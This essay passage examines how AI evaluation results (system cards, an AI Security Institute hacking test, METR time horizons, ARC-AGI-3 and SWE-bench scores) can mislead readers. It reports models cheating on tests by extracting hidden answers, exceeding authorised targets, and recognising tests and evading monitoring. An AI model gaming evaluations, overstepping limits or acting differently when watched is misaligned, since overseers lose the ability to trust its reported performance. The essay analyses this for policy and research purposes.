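The AI Security Institute also advised organisations to keep software up to date, control access to their systems and keep good logs, and it pointed them to Cyber Essentials, an existing government scheme. This advice has the features that made the Brazilian tax letters easy to adopt, since the measures are familiar and some of the help already exists. The testers left open whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company, but the advice is sensible either way, so officials could act well on the evaluation without understanding its limits. That open question would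 matter much more if they were deciding whether to let the public use the model.

Readers could have formed quite different impressions depending on which press coverage they read. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* led with the completed attack. Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* used the same evaluation to argue that the question was still open, because of the doubt about well-defended systems. Both articles had a basis in the report. The Record also reported that some researchers, including the security expert Bruce Schneier, thought early claims about Mythos risked overstating the immediate threat.

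The institute, an outside body, also found a large improvement, which is some evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic's warning was only marketing. But its published tests used practice systems, so they didn't cover the company's most striking claim, which was about unknown flaws in widely used software.

In May the institute tested a newer version of the model, which completed the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from 3 to 6 completions of the company network could easily be chance, given so few attempts (p = 0.37 by Fisher's exact test, my calculation from the two counts). The industrial result is firmer evidence of progress, because no model had finished that simulation before.

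### Did publication make the difference?

An evaluation can influence a decision even if nobody publishes it. Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos Preview after seeing its own test results, before the public saw the card. Expecting to publish may have changed the company's decision, as having to disclose a conflicting payment changed advisers' decisions in Sah and Loewenstein's experiment, but the card doesn't say so. The partner organisations received the model itself, which is far more useful than a report for finding flaws in their products.

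The ministers didn't strictly need the results to be published either, since the AI Security Institute belongs to Kendall's own department and she could have had them in private. But publication let her give businesses a reason for the advice that they could check, and it gave Ofcom something to cite. This doesn't show whether publication made anyone more likely to follow the advice.

The timing makes it impossible to isolate the evaluation's effect. Within eight days, Anthropic announced the model, withheld it and set up a programme with some of the world's largest technology firms, while journalists covered the story and the institute published its tests. Any of these could have prompted the ministers' letter to businesses. The ministers were also responding to a longer trend, as the institute had been tracking AI's hacking skills since 2023. They cited the evaluation as evidence, but they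 may already have decided to write.

Ministers could settle at least part of this with an experiment the next time they write to businesses about an AI threat. They could randomly assign half the businesses to receive only security advice, and the other half to receive the same advice with a short account of the test results. Officials could then count how many firms in each group obtained a Cyber Essentials certificate over the following year. If they added a third group whose letter also explained what the tests couldn't show, they would learn whether explaining an evaluation's limits makes firms less likely to act on it.

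## Why information about AI systems is harder to use

Much of the evidence on disclosure concerns vaccines, drugs, restaurants and public programmes, but the findings about readers should carry over to AI fairly well. People reading a system card have no more attention to spare than people hearing a drug commercial, and they too will find two figures side by side easier to judge than one alone. Developers also have much the same reasons as other sellers to pick flattering results.

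Findings about disclosure that depend on the product are less likely to carry over to AI systems. A drug company tests a pill on patients with one illness, then sells it to other patients with that illness. An AI developer tests a model on a limited set of tasks under particular settings, but customers then use it for other tasks under other settings, sometimes after the model has changed.

### Good at one task, bad at the next

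AI systems are harder to judge from a sample than restaurants are. A restaurant that keeps its counters clean probably keeps its fridge clean too, but a model can do well on one task and badly on another that looks almost the same. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that a model can therefore be very good on average but still hard to use productively. It cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that seemed similar.

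*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how seeing a language model answer one question changes people's predictions of whether it will answer another correctly. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects such as law, literature and logic.

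For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimates. When they did, they sometimes made understandable mistakes. For example, the model Llama 2 correctly worked out where a footballer was playing after several teammates swapped positions, then failed a nearly identical puzzle. People who saw the first answer had become more confident that the model would solve the second puzzle.

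Vafa and colleagues then compared such expectations with the real answers of eight models. They scored each expectation as

$$\ell_\alpha = y\,b + \alpha(1-y)(1-b),$$

where $b$ is the person's estimate after seeing the earlier answer, $y$ is 1 if the model gets the new question right and 0 if it doesn't, and $\alpha$ is the extra weight on questions it gets wrong. An $\alpha$ of 1 suits someone who would use a model that is probably right, and an $\alpha$ of 99 suits someone who wants to be 99 percent sure. After rescaling so that perfect expectations score 1, GPT-4 came top of the eight models for the first kind of user (0.569) and bottom for the second (0.379). The researchers conclude that where mistakes are costly, people can do worse with a more capable model because it gives them false confidence.

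The numbers don't fully support this conclusion. For the cautious user, all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392, so GPT-4 was hardly worse than the others. The expectations also came from a program trained to imitate the participants. A score of 0.38 implies that people would give a model roughly a 60 percent chance of being right on questions it gets wrong, which is too high. But someone who insists on being 99 percent sure wouldn't use a model they thought had a 60 percent chance of being right, so the scores don't show that cautious people would make bad decisions.

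Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) suggest in *Human Learning about AI* that people make these mistakes because they expect AI to struggle with whatever people find hard. In their study, an early version of ChatGPT and human volunteers attempted 414 school maths problems. ChatGPT got 82 percent right and the volunteers 67 percent. A problem's difficulty for people was unrelated to whether ChatGPT solved it. Another 911 participants then predicted ChatGPT's results, and 222 predicted those of a randomly chosen person. For every 10-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, participants lowered their estimate by 6.5 points for the person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT, although the correct adjustment for ChatGPT was about zero. Participants also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed a problem that was easy for people.

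In another experiment, 117 people chose whether an AI or humans should solve maths problems. Humans got 78 percent of the grade-school problems and 23 percent of the high-school problems right, while the AI got 66 percent of both. Participants didn't know all these figures, but they first practised on 60 problems, choosing a solver for each and learning whether it had succeeded. They then chose who would solve ten more problems of each type.

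| Who solves the problems | Grade-school problems right | High-school problems right | Total out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans solve both types | 7.8 | 2.3 | 10.1 |
| AI solves both types | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| Humans solve the easy type, AI the hard type | 7.8 | 6.6 | 14.4 |

Half the participants saw the AI presented as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if being typed. The rest saw it presented as a "black box". With Morgan, 34 percent gave the AI everything, compared with 15 percent with the black box, and 55 percent chose the best split, compared with 73 percent. Dreyfuss and Raux had earlier run the experiment on 309 people without labelling the problems "grade school" and "high school". There, the black box also reduced the share who gave the AI everything, but it didn't increase the share who chose the best split. The evidence that a less human presentation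 improves decisions is therefore fairly weak. More encouragingly, over half of those who saw Morgan still found the best split after plenty of practice with clearly labelled kinds of problem.

People can also reject a good system because its mistakes look stupid. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real failures by Dewey, a chatbot for parenting questions. Every answer they saw was useless, but some were on a related subject. If someone asked which car seat to buy, for example, a related answer might explain where to install one, while an unrelated answer might recommend baby food. Among parents who saw related answers, 49 percent chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39 percent of those who saw unrelated answers. Yet parents had rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful. A system card that illustrates errors with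 the most bizarre examples may therefore put readers off more than the error rate justifies.

Later experiments only partly support this account. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people used an AI that drew diagrams and made errors in 10, 30 or 50 percent of cases. People used it less when they saw more errors, but errors on easy diagrams didn't reduce their use significantly more than errors on hard ones. Perhaps people care less about what an error implies when they can see for themselves whether a diagram is right.

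*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that impressions carry over between unrelated tasks. When people finished one task with an estimate of the AI's accuracy that was 10 points higher, they started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. The study treats this as an error because people should judge each task afresh. Outside the laboratory, some carry-over is sensible because a better model is usually better at many tasks. It becomes a problem when the clinic manager sees that a system writes letters well and assumes it's also accurate with doses.

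A disclosure can reduce readers' guessing by naming the tasks that testers tried and, where possible, a similar task on which the model fails. For example, "Accurate on adults' doses, often wrong on children's" prevents the mistake readers are most likely to make, which is to assume that the model is accurate on children's doses too. Separate scores for each kind of case also help if readers can recognise the kinds. The disclosure should also name important tasks that nobody has tested, because readers will otherwise guess how well the system does them from whatever they have seen it do.

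### One model, several scores

A drug label gives results for a stated dose. An AI evaluation result depends just as much on how testers ran and scored the test, but readers often see the result without this information.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI. Sol often exploited faults in the test or used forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calls this cheating, and detected more of it in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. Sol's estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts.

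| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The lowest of the three figures is roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6's, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement. It still judged, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. That judgement would probably be more useful to a non-expert than the figures.

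The software around a model can affect its results as much as the scoring method does. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the organisation ARC Prize, tests whether models can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of results for the model, each using different software. With the standard software, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. With an adapter built on OpenAI's own features, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one step to the next and compresses long conversations.

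| Reasoning effort | Standard software | OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both columns are correct, but they are useful for different decisions. Someone comparing Astra with another company's model needs the standard score, because that test uses the same conditions for every model. The adapter score may be more informative for someone who will use Astra in a product with OpenAI's memory features.

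Readers of the news often got neither comparison. The technology news site TNW reports in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the figures that spread were 99.9 percent for Astra and 7.8 percent for Sol, although only Sol's score came from the standard software. TNW admits that it printed the same comparison. With the standard software, Astra scored 8 times as much as Sol, not 13 times. Buntz (2026) showed that better reporting was possible on launch day by putting both Astra scores in the headline *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. Experts and journalists are supposed to make technical results usable for the public, but they can also remove the detail that makes a result meaningful.

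ARC Prize now publishes both scores with their conditions, and the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explain what the two kinds of software do. This is a good start, but readers may skip the labels, just as the local officials in Spohn and colleagues' experiment took little account of how a programme had been tested. The conditions would be harder to overlook if publishers put both scores in the same sentence or refused to rank results from different set-ups in one list.

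### Faulty tests and leaked answers

Even a clearly labelled score can come from a bad test. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software faults that models have to repair, and developers long used it to advertise their models' coding ability. A repair counts as correct if it passes automatic checks that the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the audited problems.

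In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the checks required details that a correct repair didn't need. For example, one check required a specific function name that wasn't in the problem description. In another 18.8 percent, the checks tested for features that weren't in the description.

The audit found flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138 problems it covered. Those problems were difficult for a strong model, so the rate is weak evidence about the other 362. But the 82 flawed problems alone make up about 16 percent of the whole set. If a model failed all 82 and solved everything else, it would score about 84 percent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 percent, so anyone who attributed the missing 19 points to the model's own mistakes would have been badly misled.

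There was also an error in the opposite direction, because the problems and their solutions are public and developers train models on much of the same material. OpenAI found that its own GPT-5.2 and models from Anthropic and Google could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions, in some cases word for word. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. A reader can't tell from a model's total score whether flawed checks lowered it more than leaked answers raised it.

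Drug trials can be badly designed too, but AI evaluations can also mislead because the system has memorised the answers. The benchmark had also passed an unusually careful review, in which OpenAI had three experts examine each of 1,699 candidate problems and kept only 500. If that process left dozens of faulty problems, the clinic manager can't be expected to find the faults in a medical benchmark herself.

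Developers could help by stating the highest score that a benchmark's known faults allow and reporting how they checked for leaked answers. When a benchmark turns out to be faulty, somebody also has to correct the system cards that already cite it. OpenAI has stopped reporting this score and recommends that others do the same, but a buyer who saved last year's system card won't see that in it.

### Results that go out of date

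When ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, launched in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5 percent, according to ARC Prize's paper. Sol later reached 7.8 percent on the standard software, and Astra reached 62.7 percent at the start of September. The claim that AI models can barely play unfamiliar games went from accurate to false in under six months.

An AI developer can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, whereas a drug stays the same even when doctors report new side effects and its label changes. The clinic manager might decide in spring that no system is good enough with doses, and still be acting on that decision long after one has become safe. She might also choose a system for its good results, then find that an update has made it worse at the task she bought it for.

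A result can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol scored much higher once the software running it kept its earlier reasoning and compressed long conversations. This matters most for reassuring safety results. If testers report that a model couldn't complete an attack, someone with better software may later get the same model to complete it. A failed attempt is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one, which permanently establishes that the model can complete the attack.

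Every result should come with the test date and the exact version of the model. A card could also have an expiry date, after which the developer must either repeat the test or mark the result as old. This would cost money, and nobody knows whether buyers would pay attention to the date. Researchers could find out cheaply by showing people the same score, dated either last month or two years ago, and asking them to choose between systems.

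### Models that recognise a test

Some models can detect when they are being tested. METR observed substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, a safety evaluation will make it look safer than it is.

Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 10 percent of real tasks. It recognises 80 percent of tests and always follows its instructions in those, so testers see it break them only 2 percent of the time. The next version recognises 98 percent of tests, and testers see a rate of 0.2 percent. The model looks ten times safer in testing, but it still breaks its instructions in 10 percent of real tasks.

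Good results are hard to interpret when a model may recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48 percent of the time without the safeguards used in the released product, and Astra never did. Astra may be much better behaved, or it may be better at recognising this kind of test. The two percentages alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

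METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported Sol's bad behaviour. METR says it might worry more if future models showed far fewer problems, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. A non-expert would naturally assume that a model with fewer reported problems was safer.

Like some earlier products, AI models can behave differently when they are being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that reduced emissions during official tests. Its engineers installed that software on purpose, whereas a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

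A developer could report how often a model's written reasoning mentioned a test and what monitoring found during ordinary use, but outsiders would need a great deal of access to confirm the report. METR says a normal pre-release evaluation can't show whether models are merely getting better at evading monitoring. It also discloses that OpenAI had to approve its post before publication. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

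### When a danger is also a selling point

A warning that an AI model can hack also implies that the model is skilled, as critics of AI companies point out, and a security company might want to buy the model for that skill. A warning that a drug can damage the liver, by contrast, gives no reason to expect the drug to cure anything.

Such a warning can be a good reason to think better of a system. Suppose half of all systems are good at finding flaws in software. If 60 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the others carry a hacking warning, a system with the warning has an 86 percent chance of being good at finding flaws. The clinic manager can conclude much less. If the warning appears on 35 percent of the systems that write accurate notes and 30 percent of those that don't, it raises the chance that a system writes accurate notes from 50 to only 54 percent. She would be wrong to conclude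 from a hacking warning that a system is careful with doses.

People have suspected for several years that warnings about AI serve as advertising. In 2023, more than 350 researchers, executives and others signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of human extinction from AI, and Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* presented it as possible hype. That argument concerns motives rather than the effect on readers. No experiment seems to have tested whether a developer's warning about a dangerous capability makes people think its model is more capable or makes them more willing to buy it.

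The closest evidence comes from Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* In their study, 97 Americans answered questions before and after reading three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterward, they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. Their answers about AI replacing human work, including whether they would prefer an AI to a human doctor or teacher, didn't change overall. The data were about seven times more likely if there was no real change than if there was one.

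This is mild evidence against the idea that warning about AI's dangers makes it seem more capable. But the articles were about AI in general, while buyers choose between particular systems, and the researchers didn't ask whether anyone wanted to use or buy a particular one. They included this group only to check that a text could change people's opinions in one sitting, so they didn't compare its members with people who had read something else.

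Other experiments are less relevant to the question. The University of Zurich describes three in which more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about either AI's catastrophic risks or its present harms. They concerned which risks people worry about, not how capable they think AI is. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to agree with them. Explicit warnings about this tendency slightly lowered their trust in its performance (*d* = −0.11) and their intention to return to it (*d* = −0.15 and −0.11 for the two warnings). But excessive agreement is a weakness, so the result doesn't show how people would react to a warning about a powerful skill.

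A direct test would show business buyers two system cards that are identical except that one includes a true warning about hacking. Buyers would estimate how well each system writes clinical notes, then say what they would pay for it. A third card could describe the same hacking skill without calling it dangerous. If buyers would pay the same with this card as with the warning, the skill itself would explain the attraction. A higher price with the warning would suggest that calling the skill dangerous made the system more attractive. Until someone runs such a test, developers could reduce the risk of a false impression by stating next to the warning that the result has no bearing on ordinary work such as drafting notes.

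### Trying the system first

AI users have one advantage over patients taking a drug, because they can sometimes check for themselves how well the product works. A patient who recovers can't easily tell whether the pill helped, but the clinic manager can compare a system's drafts with notes her doctors have already written. Where people can check the answers, trying the system could correct a false impression left by an inflated benchmark score or an exaggerated warning.

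The experiments suggest that learning from one's own use works only under fairly good conditions. Most participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's maths experiment found the best split between humans and AI, but they had 60 practice problems, clear labels and immediate feedback. Participants in Erlei and colleagues' market also got immediate feedback, but after 30 rounds they still underestimated how many systems were bad. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* gives theoretical reasons why this learning is slow when ability is uneven. Each success is evidence mainly about similar tasks, and the user may not know which tasks are similar for the AI.

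Everyday tasks may also give people the wrong idea of how much AI helps. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports three preregistered studies using easy and difficult versions of common tasks, and concludes that people overestimate the benefits of AI on the easy ones. People are most likely to try those tasks first. A quick, fluent thank-you letter is also poor evidence about whether a system will get a prescription right.

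Disclosure and trials could work well together if the disclosure listed what to try. Suppose a system makes an error in 40 percent of notes about children's doses, and such notes are 5 percent of the clinic's work. If the manager picks 40 notes at random, she has about a 45 percent chance of seeing no error of this kind. If the card lists children's doses as a weak point, she can pick ten notes about children's doses instead, and her chance of seeing no error falls to 0.6 percent.
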